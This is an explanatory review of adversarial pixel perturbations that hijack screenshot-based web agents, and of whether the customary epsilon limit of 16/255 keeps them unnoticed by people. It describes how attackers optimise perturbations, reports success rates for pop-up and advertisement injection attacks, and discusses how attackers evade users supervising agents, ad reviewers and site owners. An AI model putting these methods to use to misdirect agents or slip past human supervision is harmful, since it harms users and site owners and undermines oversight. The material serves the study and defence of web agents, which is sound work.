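# How visible are adversarial pixel changes on webpages? Human perception and the epsilon threshold for stealth

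## How a web agent sees a page, and what epsilon measures

A web agent is an AI system that carries out tasks in a browser for its user, such as searching a shop, filling in a form or booking a room. Many web agents work from a screenshot of the page, which a model that handles both images and text uses to choose the next click. Anyone who supplies the page, or a single image on it, supplies part of the model's input, and an attacker can alter the pixels so that the agent takes an action the attacker chose. This alteration is called a perturbation, a set of small changes to an image's pixel values meant to change a model's output. Papers on these attacks usually cap the change to any one colour value at a number called epsilon, often 16/255, and treat changes within this limit as invisible to people.

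### From page to click

The browser turns a page's code into a grid of pixels. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, which are whole numbers from 0 (none of that colour) to 255 (the most the screen can show). *WebInject* (Wang, Bloch and colleagues, 2025), which presents an attack on web agents, traces what happens next. The computer converts the pixel values according to the monitor's colour profile, a file that describes how that type of monitor shows colour. The screenshot holds the converted values, and the agent's software resizes it to dimensions the model accepts, which for the open model Qwen2.5-VL are multiples of 28 pixels. The model takes in the resized image, the user's instruction and a list of the agent's earlier actions, and outputs a short piece of text, such as click((x,y)) to click a given point. The browser carries out the click, the page changes, and a new screenshot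 starts the next round.

Commercial systems run the same loop. Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, the developer documentation for desktop control by its Claude models, gives the example of a left click at [512, 742], measured in screenshot pixels from the top left corner. The developer's program performs the click and returns the result, usually followed by a new screenshot. This repeats until the model requests no further action.

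Because of the resizing, the person and the model get different pictures. According to Anthropic's *Best practices for computer and browser use with Claude* (2026), the Claude 4.6 models accept images of up to 1568 pixels on the long edge and 1.15 million pixels in total, Claude Opus 4.7 accepts up to 2576 and 3.75 million, and the service shrinks anything larger. When a 3840 × 2160 screenshot is reduced to 1280 × 720, a checkbox 16 pixels wide shrinks to about 5. Each block of nine pixels becomes roughly one, so changes that alternate from pixel to pixel should largely cancel before the model receives the image, though they remain on the person's screen. Claude can recover some of the lost detail by requesting a close-up of part of the screen at full resolution.

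Some web agents work only from screenshots, while others also use the page's HTML code or the browser's tree of page elements. *SnapGuard* (2026), a method for detecting attacks of this kind, reserves the name "screenshot-based web agent" for the first group. *Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that pair the screenshot with a numbered list of clickable elements. The model answers with a command such as "Click [21]", and the agent's software extracts the command, looks up element 21 and clicks it. The model still needs the screenshot to tell similar elements apart, such as two product photographs, so a perturbation can affect that choice. An agent that reads only the page's text never receives the perturbation.

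### How an attacker finds a perturbation

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, describe the attacker's task for image classifiers, which sort images into fixed categories. Given an image and a chosen category, the attacker looks for a second image, close to the first, that the model puts in that category. With a web agent, the target is an action instead of a category. *SnapGuard* treats writing instructions into the page for the model to read as a separate form of attack. A perturbation need not contain words, and a person who notices it may see only noise.

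The usual search requires white-box access, which means the attacker knows the model's parameters, the numbers set during training. The attacker first defines a loss, a quantity that falls as the target action becomes more probable. Wang and colleagues take the negative logarithm of the probability that the model outputs the target action, and sum it over several likely user instructions, monitors and invented action histories, so that one perturbation can work for all of them. The attacker then uses the parameters to calculate the gradient of the loss, which is how fast the loss would rise or fall if a given colour value in the image increased slightly, calculated for every such value.

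The attacker then repeatedly moves every colour value a small step in the direction that lowers the loss and cuts back any value that is further from the original than the limit allows. In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) used steps of 1 on the 0-to-255 scale and, for a limit of 16, repeated them 20 times, which is enough for changes to reach the limit. The method is now called projected gradient descent, where "projected" refers to the cutting back. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) describes a common variant that starts from a random point inside the limit. In the version in *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025), each step uses only the sign of the gradient, so all values move by the same amount regardless of how steep their gradients are.

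*MIRAGE* (Dai, Ma and colleagues, 2026), another attack on web agents, changes each colour value in steps of 2, up to a limit of 16. A value that starts at 128 reaches 144 after eight steps upward. A ninth step would bring it to 146, but the projection returns it to 144, where it stays until the gradient points the other way. *MIRAGE* runs for about 5,000 rounds of stepping and projection, and *WebInject* for 2,500.

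For a web agent, the gradient has to pass back through every step between the page and the model, but neither the colour conversion nor the usual resizing code allows this. Wang and colleagues therefore trained a small neural network to imitate the colour conversion for each monitor, and replaced the resizing code with a version that gradients can pass through. In their tests, perturbations never worked when they were computed on the screenshot and then copied onto the page without accounting for the conversion.

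### Epsilon on one pixel

Write δ for the perturbation, with one entry for each colour value in the image. The L-infinity norm of δ is its largest entry, ignoring plus and minus signs, and epsilon (ε) is the ceiling on that norm:

‖δ‖∞ = max(|δ₁|, |δ₂|, …, |δₙ|) ≤ ε

Suppose an orange-brown pixel has the values red 200, green 120 and blue 40, and epsilon is 16/255. Red can then take any value from 184 to 216, green from 104 to 136 and blue from 24 to 56. The three values can change independently, so the pixel may become lighter or darker, or keep about the same brightness and shift towards red or green.

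At the ends of the scale some of this room disappears. Kurakin and colleagues give the exact rule for cutting back a new value x′ when the original value is x:

min(255, x + ε, max(0, x − ε, x′))

A white pixel has x = 255 in all three colours. With ε at 16, each value can fall as low as 239 but cannot rise, because 255 is the maximum. A black pixel's values are 0, so they can rise to 16 but cannot fall. A perturbation can therefore only darken a white background and only lighten pure black text.

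Much of an ordinary webpage is white, and white pixels can only get darker. Two neighbouring mid-grey pixels that start out equal can end up 32 steps apart if one rises by 16 and the other falls by 16, whereas two white neighbours can end up at most 16 apart. But no white pixels can get lighter to offset the darker ones. If half the values on a white page drop by 16, the average drops by 8, and the page turns slightly grey as well as grainy. Lowering only the blue values gives a faint yellow, and lowering only the red gives a faint blue-green. How visible these changes are depends on luminance and contrast, which are not simply proportional to the stored values.

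| Epsilon | Share of full range | Written on a 0-to-1 scale | Written on a −1-to-1 scale | Lowest value for a white pixel | Range for a value of 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 1.6% | 0.016 | 0.031 | 251 | 124–132 |
| 8/255 | 3.1% | 0.031 | 0.063 | 247 | 120–136 |
| 16/255 | 6.3% | 0.063 | 0.125 | 239 | 112–144 |
| 32/255 | 12.5% | 0.125 | 0.251 | 223 | 96–160 |

The middle columns of the table show the different ways papers write the same limit. Kurakin and colleagues keep pixels as whole numbers and write 16, while the web-agent papers write 16/255. Carlini and Wagner rescale pixels to run from 0 to 1, where the same limit is 0.063. Some software uses a scale from −1 to 1, which is twice as wide, so the number doubles to 0.125. Without a stated scale, "0.063" can therefore mean sixteen steps or eight. *Foolbox* (2017), a software package for testing models against such attacks,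 avoids the problem by dividing every difference by the full range of allowed values.

### What epsilon leaves open

Epsilon limits how much each colour value can change, but not how many values change or how the changes are arranged. In a 1280 × 720 screenshot, all of the roughly 2.8 million colour values (three for each of 921,600 pixels) may change by the full epsilon at once. On a blank white page with an epsilon of 16/255, an attacker could lower every value from 255 to 239, which gives an even pale grey. Making the same change only to randomly scattered pixels gives a fine grain, and making it only inside large block letters gives pale grey writing on white. All three versions have the same L-infinity norm, but people probably wouldn't find them equally easy to see. Changing a single pixel from white to black gives the largest possible norm, even though the rest of the page stays the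 same.

Carlini and Wagner acknowledged this when they adopted the measure along with two others, the number of changed pixels and the Euclidean distance. They wrote that "no distance metric is a perfect measure of human perceptual similarity" and left the search for a better one to later work.

*MIRAGE* shows that two attacks with the same epsilon may be very different. Dai and colleagues first have an image generator redraw a region of about 300 × 300 pixels. They then add changes capped at 16/255 to the darkest 30% of the region's pixels, because they expect people to be less sensitive to changes in dark areas. This second step affects some 27,000 pixels, or 3% of a 1280 × 720 screenshot. The same loss guides both steps, but the cap applies only to the second. The finished image can therefore differ from the original by much more than 16 steps, so the quoted epsilon does not measure the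 total change a viewer might notice.

### The whole page, or one image on it

Attack papers also differ in what they let the attacker alter. In *WebInject*, the attacker controls the page's source code, either as its administrator or after breaking in. The attacker inserts code that reads the pixels the browser has drawn, adds the perturbation and writes the result back over them. The original buttons and links stay on top, fully transparent, so clicks still work. To suit several monitors, Wang and colleagues restrict the perturbation to the area the monitors share. For a 24-inch iMac (4480 × 2520) and a 15-inch MacBook Air (2880 × 1864), that area would be 2880 × 1864 pixels, the laptop's entire screen. The same perturbation covers white margins, body text and photographs, and a person who opens the page sees it too.

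Han and colleagues assume an attacker with much less control, who supplies one picture, such as a product thumbnail or a profile photograph, and cannot change anything else on the page. The limit is again 16/255, but it applies only to that picture. Because the attacker must finish the picture before knowing where it will appear or what will surround it, Han and colleagues compute the perturbation over many rearranged versions of the page. They left *WebInject* out of their comparison because it assumes the attacker controls the entire page.

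A page-wide perturbation has to go unnoticed by human viewers on flat white areas and around the edges of letters. A perturbation confined to a product photograph occupies a small part of the screen, and the photograph's textures and shadows may help hide it, although viewers can compare it with the untouched page around it. Findings about photographs therefore apply more directly to attacks through a single image than to attacks through the whole page.

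Epsilon can be small enough that the changes are surely hard to see, or large enough that they are obvious. Carlini and Wagner made an image classifier fail by altering only the lowest-order bit of each pixel, a change of 1 on a scale of 0 to 255, and called such changes impossible to detect visually. Kurakin and colleagues raised epsilon as far as 128 and found that large values, used in a single-step attack, made photographs unrecognisable even to people. Commonly used limits lie between these two values, much closer to the lower one. At what epsilon, if any, does a person looking at a webpage fail to notice the change?

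## Why an attacker would want the change to go unnoticed

The visibility of a perturbation matters only if somebody is looking at the page and would act on what they saw. The web-agent papers briefly justify the need for stealth, meaning that an observer does not notice the attack, and then express it as a limit on epsilon. Other researchers doubt that attackers need stealth at all.

### The reasons in the attack papers

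In *WebInject*, Wang and colleagues give the attacker two goals, effectiveness and stealth. The agent must perform the target action, which might be clicking an advertisement that earns the attacker money, visiting a malicious page or downloading malware. The page must also look normal to ordinary users, because users who noticed a change could report it or avoid the page. Wang and colleagues criticise earlier pop-up attacks because users typically see the window.

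An attacker who administers the page only has to hide the change from visitors. An intruder also has to hide it from the site owner, who can read the page's source code, including the script that draws the perturbation. Keeping the pixel changes small does not hide that script.

For an attacker who controls a site's code, the main advantage of a perturbation may be that it misdirects agents while letting people use the page as usual. The attacker could instead make the site's real buttons start the download, but then human visitors would trigger it too, and some would complain.

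The attacker in *MIRAGE* has much less control. Dai and colleagues assume an honest website where a merchant or advertiser supplies the content of one area, such as an ad slot, a sponsored card or a product picture. This attacker cannot change the site's own buttons, the page code, the browser or the agent's instructions. In one example, the user asks the agent to add the series *The Wire* to a watchlist, but the advertiser wants it to click a "See All Where To Watch" button inside an ad. Dai and colleagues' threat model, which defines what the attacker can and cannot do, requires the picture to look plausible and rules out conspicuous overlays and strong pixel noise. This seems to be because a trusted site would not show such things, or would not show them for long.

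The region that *MIRAGE* redraws can look plainly different from the original and still pass for an ordinary advertisement. Dai and colleagues claim "human-imperceptible stealth" for *MIRAGE*, but their user study asked people which of two screenshots looked malicious, which tests suspicion rather than whether people can see the change.

Han and colleagues also limit the attacker to a single picture, but their threat model doesn't include stealth as an aim. They want to know how badly an agent can fail against a capable attacker. They follow standard practice in capping the perturbation at 16/255, to help keep the picture similar to the original. Another paper uses the same cap as a secrecy requirement.

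### Who might notice

Users are in very different positions, and others might also spot a change. The entries below are inferences from what each observer can see and do, not measurements.

| Observer | Has the clean original to compare? | How long they look | What they can do if they notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| User watching the agent | Rarely, though they may remember the page | Seconds per page, mostly following the agent's actions | Stop the agent before it acts |
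| User who looks only at the result | No, and may never see the page | No time on the page, a moment on the receipt or summary | Cancel an order or dispute a payment afterwards |
| Ordinary visitor | No, apart from memory | As long as the visit lasts | Leave the page or report it |
| Site owner | Yes for the site's own pages, no for pictures from merchants | Irregularly, but with no time limit | Restore the page, remove the picture, close the merchant's account |
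| Advertisement reviewer | No, sees only the submitted version | Probably briefly | Reject the advertisement before anyone else sees it |
| Automated filter | Sometimes, as a stored copy | Time hardly matters | Block the content or pass it to a person |

The number of viewers matters as well as their position. Suppose one viewer in a thousand notices a change and reports it. A user watching a single run of the agent would almost certainly miss it, but a page with 10,000 daily visits would produce about ten reports a day. An attacker who alters a busy page therefore needs a much lower detection rate than one who has to evade a single supervisor.

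If the user sees only the result, the look of the page doesn't matter. *WebTrap* (2026), which presents an attack that hijacks a browser agent partway through a task, treats stealth in this sense and criticizes earlier attacks for disrupting the work the user asked for. A merchant with one altered picture can meet this standard quite easily, because a user who asks for a carpet still gets one, but from the attacker's listing. Han and colleagues also found that when the attacker's item was on the page but unrelated to the request, agents picked it between 1.8% and 3.0% of the time across four agent set-ups, so purchases strange enough to alert the user should be uncommon.

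How visible a perturbation is to people has little to do with whether a filter catches it. A program that compares a picture with a stored copy can detect a change of one step in one colour value as reliably as a black square, so no epsilon above zero protects an attacker from it. A filter without the original has to rely on the picture's content, for instance by reading any text in it, so a perturbation without words may get past it whether or not people can see the change.

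### Attacks that anyone can see

Some attacks are not hidden. In *Attacking Vision-Language Computer Agents via Pop-ups*, Zhang, Yu and Yang (2024) showed agents pop-ups that people would normally recognise and ignore. Each pop-up contained a short phrase based on the user's request, an instruction to click at certain coordinates and a false "OK" button. Zhang and colleagues tested five commercial models on two sets of computer tasks, OSWorld and VisualWebArena. On average, agents clicked the pop-up in 86% of the steps where one was on screen. Among agents that worked from screenshots alone, the rate ranged from 80% for Gemini 1.5 to 100% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Zhang and colleagues argue that whether humans can see or recognise the attack is "not essential" if the agent works with little or no supervision.

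Much of this success depended on knowing what the user wanted. With GPT-4-Turbo reading screenshots, the success rate was 93% when the pop-up echoed the user's real request and 54% when another model had to guess the request from the screen. A false virus warning still reached 90% in that setup, but only 1% with GPT-4o on VisualWebArena, where the agent also received a text description of the page. Replacing "OK" with "ADVERTISEMENT" lowered GPT-4-Turbo's rate only to 67%, and an instruction to ignore pop-ups did not lower it at all. Agents clicked blank pop-ups in only 2% of steps, so the attack depended on the pop-up's text.

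*AdInject* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), by a different group from *WebInject*, tested attacks through advertisements. The attacker knew neither the model nor the user's request. The advertisement was titled "CRITICAL NOTIFICATION" and told the reader to click "Close AD" to reach content needed for the task. Clicking opened a page the attacker controlled. On VisualWebArena, agents that received both a screenshot and a text description of the page clicked in 94% of trials with GPT-4o and 67% with Claude 3.7. An ordinary coffee advertisement drew no clicks from either model. On web tasks in OSWorld with screenshots alone, click rates ranged from 95% for GPT-4o to 24% for UI-TARS, a model built for operating graphical interfaces.

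These advertisements had to be fairly conspicuous to work. A pop-up covering 8% of the screen succeeded in 94% of trials. Enlarging it to 12% made almost no difference, but shrinking it to 4% cut the success rate to 38%. Banners reached 77% and sidebar advertisements 81%. General warnings about distractions or advertisements left the rate above 92%, but a warning that named the "Close AD" button reduced it to 57% at best.

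The click often did not change the outcome of the task. GPT-4o completed 46% of its tasks with the advertisement on the page and 45% without it, because it could usually go back and continue. By contrast, Zhang and colleagues' pop-ups cut task success by 47%, and a user who found a task unfinished might well wonder why.

Visible attacks do not always succeed this often. When Dai and colleagues tried pop-ups on four open models, the agents adopted the attacker's action in only 15% to 29% of tasks. To succeed, the attack had to make the agent name one particular action elsewhere on the page, which is probably harder than getting it to click the pop-up itself.

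The two earlier studies used models from 2024 and early 2025, but researchers still study visible attacks. *ANGLER* (2026), a benchmark for web agents, includes pop-ups, banners and advertisements alongside instructions placed in ordinary posts. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that attacks delivered through the displayed page and adapted to the defences in place compromised agents in over 90% of cases on average. That rate does not measure whether a person would have noticed anything wrong with the pages.

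### The objection of Gilmer and colleagues

Doubts about stealth are older than web agents. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, examined the security arguments behind research on small perturbations, which at that time mostly concerned image classifiers. They sorted attackers by what they are free to submit:

- **Indistinguishable perturbation.** The attacker receives an image and must return one that no human can tell from it.
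- **Content-preserving perturbation.** The image may change visibly as long as its content survives. Someone who streams a boxing match illegally can crop the picture to get past a copyright filter, because the viewers only want to see the fight.
- **Non-suspicious input.** The attacker may submit anything that looks real to a human. A banned person who walks past both a face-recognition camera and a guard needs a disguise that looks like a face.
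- **Content-constrained input.** The attacker may submit anything that carries a certain payload, such as the sales message in a spam email.
- **Unconstrained input.** Anything goes, as when a thief tries to unlock a stolen phone in private.

Gilmer and colleagues then looked for a real product, service or system whose attackers had to meet the first condition, and could not find a compelling one. The usual example was a stop sign altered so slightly that people would not notice, but a self-driving car would misread it. An attacker who wants a crash can put a bag over the sign or knock it down, which requires no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light. Gilmer and colleagues suggest asking whether a motivated attacker would choose a proposed attack over cruder methods.

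Gilmer and colleagues conceded that a less noticeable attack can have advantages. The attacker may be able to deny it more easily and use it for longer before anyone detects it. But these advantages are matters of degree, and an attacker who fails with an invisible change can still try a visible one. Gilmer and colleagues also pointed out that whether people can distinguish two images depends on how much time they have and whether they are motivated to look for differences. No single epsilon threshold could therefore apply to every observer in the table above.

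The pop-up and advertisement results support this objection, at least for unattended agents. A perturbation like the one in *WebInject* requires the model's parameters and thousands of optimisation rounds, whereas the advertisement in *AdInject* is a few lines of text.

### What visibility costs the attacker

An attacker may want the change to go unnoticed so that the attack lasts. One click may be enough for someone who wants to install malware on one machine, but a merchant who wants agents to keep choosing a certain listing profits from every extra day the attack works. A single report from a human visitor could end it for all agents at once. Some attackers on live websites hide written instructions from human readers, which suggests they care whether visitors notice.

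An attacker with one slot must first get the picture past review, because a rejected picture never reaches an agent. *AdInject* describes the screening of malicious advertisements as relatively lenient, but its own advertisements ran on a mock server that the researchers wrote, so no reviewer had to judge their false notice and false close button. The tests of the one-picture attacks didn't involve a reviewer either, since Dai and colleagues edited stored screenshots and Han and colleagues swapped the picture inside their own browser. It is still unknown how visible a change reviewers would tolerate, which is probably the most important question for this attacker.

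Supervision by the user would also give the attacker a reason to hide. OpenAI's Operator, a commercial browser agent, had a watch mode for such supervision. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), Tang, Chen and colleagues had people supervise an agent in a similar mode, in which they could monitor it, override it and let it resume. The pages contained dark patterns, which are designs that push users into choices they might not otherwise make, such as pre-ticked consent boxes. Supervision helped people and agents avoid more of these patterns, but they still fell for some, and the supervisors' attention narrowed and their mental workload rose. *EIA* (2024), which presents an attack that injects content into pages to collect personal data, similarly concludes that attackers can, with some extra effort, blend the additions into the page well enough to make human supervision unreliable.

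Human supervision weakens the claim that visibility is unimportant. Zhang and colleagues set the human viewer aside in their argument, but they end by asking users to oversee their agents carefully. However, a supervisor mostly watches what the agent does, and can see it click an unrelated advertisement however faint the perturbation was. An attack that moves the click from one suitable product to another gives the supervisor much less to notice.

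### Imperceptible or unsuspicious

A change is imperceptible if an observer cannot tell the altered version from the clean one. It is unsuspicious if the observer takes it for a normal part of the page, even if they can see it. Epsilon measures distance from an original, so it directly concerns only imperceptibility. A picture can stay within a small epsilon and still look wrong because of an odd grain, or exceed any usual epsilon and look normal.

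*SusBench* (2025) shows that people can take plainly visible additions to a website as normal. The study added pop-ups, protection plans and promotional offers to websites that 29 people then used. Afterwards, the researchers asked the participants whether anything had seemed unusual and why there were so many of these offers. Twenty-five believed that the additions came from the websites, and four suspected the study. One participant said that outside a study they would "probably not really blink at it". The additions resembled everyday content on shopping sites, so the result is weak evidence of how people would react to coloured noise.

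The merchant or advertiser with one slot needs a picture that doesn't look suspicious. The attacker chooses the photograph, and reviewers and visitors have never seen a clean version of it. In the scheme of Gilmer and colleagues, this attacker may submit anything that looks like a real advertisement, or like the product if the picture has to sell one. The attacker therefore doesn't need to limit how far the picture differs from an earlier photograph, except to keep visible noise down.

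A malicious administrator is in much the same position. Visitors to a new page have nothing to compare it with, and the administrator could give it a textured background from the start so that some added grain looks like part of the design. People seldom open pages built only for unattended agents, so an attacker who builds one doesn't have to meet either standard as long as no filter blocks the page.

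An intruder who alters someone else's page comes closest to needing an imperceptible change, because regular visitors know what the page normally looks like and grain across a white background has no obvious innocent explanation. But visitors are comparing the page with a memory, so they would probably miss differences they could see with both versions side by side. The owner can view the two versions together or have a program compare the files, in which case a small epsilon no longer helps the intruder.

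## Where the 8/255 and 16/255 limits come from

*WebInject* (Wang et al.) reports that its attack is both effective and stealthy, but the supporting results are all attack success rates. For stealth, it offers only its limit of 16/255 and some pictures of altered pages.

The claim that users will not notice the change therefore depends on the choice of 16/255. Wang and colleagues defend that choice in one sentence, where they describe testing limits from 4/255 to 32/255. They write that values up to 16/255 are "generally considered stealthy" in earlier work, and they cite two papers. Both papers study models that answer questions about pictures, and neither involves webpages.

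### The two papers cited for stealth

Qi, Henderson and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models*, used perturbations to jailbreak a model, which means getting it to give answers that its developers trained it to refuse. They altered a photograph of a panda to make the model more likely to produce 66 hateful sentences. When they then showed the model the altered panda together with other harmful requests, it complied more often, even on subjects that the 66 sentences didn't cover. They did this with limits of 16/255, 32/255 and 64/255, and also with no limit, in which case they started from random noise instead of the panda.

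The study's human evaluation covered the model's answers, not whether the panda looked altered. Qi and colleagues wrote 40 harmful requests, collected ten answers to each and checked by hand whether the answers did what the request asked. They state that perturbations used for jailbreaking are "not necessarily imperceptible", so defences that assume small changes no longer apply. This fits the attacker they have in mind, who wants forbidden answers and can upload the picture themselves, so no one else needs to see it. In the scheme of Gilmer and colleagues, such an attacker may submit anything.

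Qi and colleagues call 16/255 "tight" in the sense that it leaves the attacker's search little room. They compared a search over pixel values with a search over words, and the pixel search came closer to its goal even under the 16/255 limit. They also say that nearly imperceptible changes are typically enough to fool an image classifier, without giving a number.

The second paper gives the claim more support, but only by asserting it. In *An Image Is Worth 1000 Lies*, Luo, Gu and colleagues (2024) looked for a single altered picture that makes a model give the same answer, usually "unknown", whatever the question. One use they propose is for people to alter their own photographs so that a model can't extract private details from them. Those people presumably still want friends to see a normal photograph, so invisibility matters here in a way it doesn't for jailbreaking.

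Luo and colleagues write that they clip the perturbation at epsilon "to ensure the invisibility of the image perturbation". In their experimental settings, they set the limit to 16/255 without giving a reason or a source. They test the perturbations on everyday photographs from MS-COCO, a public collection, and count how often three models produce the target text. They don't test whether people can see the change. Luo and colleagues therefore assume what Wang and colleagues cite them for.

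Even a successful viewing test in either paper would have been weak evidence about webpages. MiniGPT-4, the main model in the jailbreaking study, receives pictures of 224 × 224 pixels, or about 50,000 pixels. Wang and colleagues' default monitor is 4K, with about 8.3 million pixels, some 165 times as many. The jailbreaking picture is a photograph, whereas much of a webpage is flat white. These differences could affect how visible the changes are, even though epsilon is the same in both cases.

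### How the numbers became customary

Research on small perturbations began with a much lower limit than 8/255. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy altered a photograph of a panda so that GoogLeNet, a classifier that took 224 × 224 pixel images, labeled it a gibbon. Their epsilon was 0.007 on the model's input scale, or about one step on the 0-to-255 scale.

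They chose so small a value because of how computers store pictures. An ordinary image file keeps 8 bits per colour value, so it can't record a difference smaller than one step. They argued that a sensible classifier should not change its answer because of a difference too small for the file to hold. The argument concerns numerical precision, and it would hold even if people could see single steps.

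For handwritten digits, Goodfellow and colleagues set epsilon to 0.25, a quarter of the full range. They justified this by saying that people could still read the digits. The images measure 28 × 28 pixels and are almost purely black and white, and a change of that size is easy to see. The paper therefore bases one limit on storage precision and the other on legibility, and neither requires that viewers fail to notice the change.

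The 16/255 limit appears in *Adversarial examples in the physical world* by Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio. They tested limits from 2/255 to 128/255 on 299 × 299 pixel photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection. In later experiments they stayed at 16/255 or below, explaining that changes of this size look like slight noise, if people perceive them at all, and that attacks within this range already fool the classifier often.

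The first reason is about human perception, but it is the researchers' impression, not the result of a viewing test. The second is about the model. A limit chosen this way is a compromise between a perturbation that looks faint and one that fools the model. This may be the closest thing to an origin for the belief that people can't see changes of up to 16/255, although Kurakin and colleagues state it more cautiously than many later papers do.

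The 2017 competition on attacks and defences at NIPS, a large machine-learning conference, made such limits a rule. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio were among the organisers. Entrants in the attack tracks received pictures of 299 × 299 pixels and an epsilon between 4/255 and 16/255, and their altered pictures had to stay within it. Software then scored each attack by how often it fooled the defending classifiers. Without a limit, an entrant could have replaced a picture of a dog with a picture of a cat. Any limit that prevented this and applied equally to everyone would do, so the organisers didn't need to know what viewers would notice.

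The other familiar value, 8/255, comes largely from *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), in which Madry, Makelov and colleagues trained classifiers on perturbed pictures to make them harder to fool. They set epsilon to 8/255 for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour pictures (32 × 32 pixels), and to 0.3 of the full range for handwritten digits. They didn't derive the value of 8 from data on human viewers. They took the L-infinity limit from earlier work as a natural way to describe a small change, and left fuller measures of how similar two pictures look to future research.

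People usually view a 32 × 32 picture enlarged, so each pixel appears as a visible square. On a webpage shown on a 4K monitor, a pixel is a tiny dot. Changing single pixels by 8 steps therefore produces coarse coloured blocks in the enlarged picture but very fine grain on the webpage, so an 8/255 limit taken from these small pictures allows a different visible pattern when applied to webpages.

Han and colleagues use a limit of 16/255, twice what Madry and colleagues allowed on colour pictures. They cite Madry and colleagues for this limit, but their wording suggests they are citing the general practice of limiting the largest change. They say the limit is meant to "help keep" the picture similar, which is a weaker claim than invisibility and easier to defend.

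### Limits and stealth checks in attacks on agents

Han and colleagues call their attack WebMirage, which is unrelated to MIRAGE. They compare it with two earlier attacks that also alter a single picture. VWA-Adv, from *Dissecting Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LM Agents* (Wu, Shah and colleagues, 2025), aims to mislead the agent by changing what the model writes about the picture, such as a caption. Chameleon, from *Environmental Injection Attacks against GUI Agents in Realistic Dynamic Environments* (2025), computes the perturbation over many page contexts so that it would keep working when the rest of the page changed. Han and colleagues reran both attacks under their own limit, and the table lists those runs.

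| Attack | Epsilon | Area under the limit | How the researchers checked stealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebInject, by Wang and colleagues | 16/255, with 4/255 to 32/255 in a further test | The screen area that all target monitors share | Example pictures |
| MIRAGE, by Dai and colleagues | 16/255 for the added noise only | The darkest 30% of a region of about 300 × 300 pixels | Two computed scores, example pictures and a vote among 30 people |
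| WebMirage, by Han and colleagues | 16/255, with 8/255 and 32/255 in a further test | One picture on the page | Example pictures |
| VWA-Adv, as run by Han and colleagues | 16/255 | One picture on the page | No check beyond the limit |
| Chameleon, as run by Han and colleagues | 16/255 | One picture on the page | No check beyond the limit |

*Attacking Multimodal OS Agents with Malicious Image Patches* (Aichberger, Paren and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to agents that operate a whole computer and confines the changes to part of what the agent sees. Wang and colleagues briefly call such perturbations stealthy in reviewing earlier attacks, again without mentioning any viewers.

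Example pictures are the most common check in the table. Han and colleagues show a Walmart page with the altered product picture at 8/255 and 16/255, and enlarged crops of the picture at 8/255, 16/255 and 32/255. Readers can judge these for themselves, which is better than having only a number. But shrinking a page to fit into a paper removes much of its fine grain, while enlarging a crop magnifies the grain, and neither looks the way the page does on a monitor. The researchers also choose which examples to print, and the pictures don't measure what share of users would notice the change.

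Dai and colleagues also computed two scores for each attack. LPIPS uses the internal features of a neural network to measure how different two images look, and a lower score means they are more alike. Total variation measures roughness by adding up the differences between neighbouring pixels. Anyone with the images can repeat both calculations. The scores below are multiplied by 100, as in the paper. The last row comes from a version of MIRAGE that spreads the noise over the whole region instead of only its dark pixels.

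| Attack, as run by Dai and colleagues | LPIPS | Total variation |
|---|---|---|
| WebInject | 27.5 | 6.6 |
| EIA | 20.9 | 3.5 |
| Pop-up | 9.3 | 4.1 |
| MIRAGE | 6.8 | 3.7 |
| MIRAGE with noise over the whole region | 10.6 | 4.3 |

MIRAGE has the best LPIPS score, and Dai and colleagues present this as evidence of stealth. But the pop-up, which anybody can see, beats WebInject on LPIPS by a factor of three. This is probably because LPIPS averages over the image, and a pop-up leaves most of the page untouched, whereas WebInject alters all of it. On total variation, EIA does slightly better than MIRAGE, even though Dai and colleagues describe EIA's added text as highly conspicuous. A low score on either measure is therefore poor evidence that people will overlook an attack, at least when comparing different kinds of attack.

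The scores are more useful for comparing two versions of the same attack. When Dai and colleagues let the noise cover the whole region, the LPIPS score rose from 6.8 to 10.6, while the attack's success rate rose only from 95.7% to 97.4%. The cap on each colour value was apparently 16/255 in both versions, so epsilon alone would not distinguish them.

Dai and colleagues also contradict Wang and colleagues about WebInject. They write that users can easily detect its full-screen noise, and most people in their vote picked WebInject's screenshot over MIRAGE's as the malicious one. However, they had no access to the original attack's code, so they tested a rebuilt version that left out the part that adapts it to several monitors, and they used 720p screenshots. Still, the disagreement shows that 16/255 is less widely accepted as stealthy than the sentence in *WebInject* suggests.

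MIRAGE, Dai and colleagues' own attack, has a similar weakness. They concede that it can leave a noticeable patch on a plain, light-coloured background, and they advise attackers to pick regions with dark, complex pictures. Part of that patch probably comes from the redrawing step, which has no epsilon limit. But if a change's visibility depends on the background, an epsilon limit that ignores the background can't guarantee that the change will go unnoticed.

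### What a shared limit is good for

The 16/255 limit is a convention that began with researchers' impressions of photographs and the needs of competitions, and later papers adopted it. The papers behind it did not measure a detection threshold, which is the smallest change that viewers notice at a stated rate, for a given task and viewing conditions. To measure one, researchers would have to show people clean and perturbed images at several values of epsilon and record how often people can tell them apart.

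Some researchers use epsilon as a measure of the attacker's strength. *Securing Vision-Language Models with a Robust Encoder Against Jailbreak and Adversarial Attacks* (2024) proposes a defence and tests it against the jailbreaking method of Qi and colleagues at 16/255 and 128/255, treating the larger value as the stronger attack. At 128/255, a colour value can move by half the full range, which is too much to expect the change to stay hidden. The test is meant to show whether the defence still holds when the attacker has far more freedom, so it doesn't require the change to be hidden.

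A common limit lets researchers compare attacks fairly. Han and colleagues gave all the perturbation attacks they tested the same limit of 16/255. On tasks with SeeAct, an agent that works on ordinary websites, WebMirage succeeded in 90.0% of cases, Chameleon in 16.7% and VWA-Adv in 14.5%. Because all three had the same limit, a looser limit can't explain WebMirage's higher success rate.

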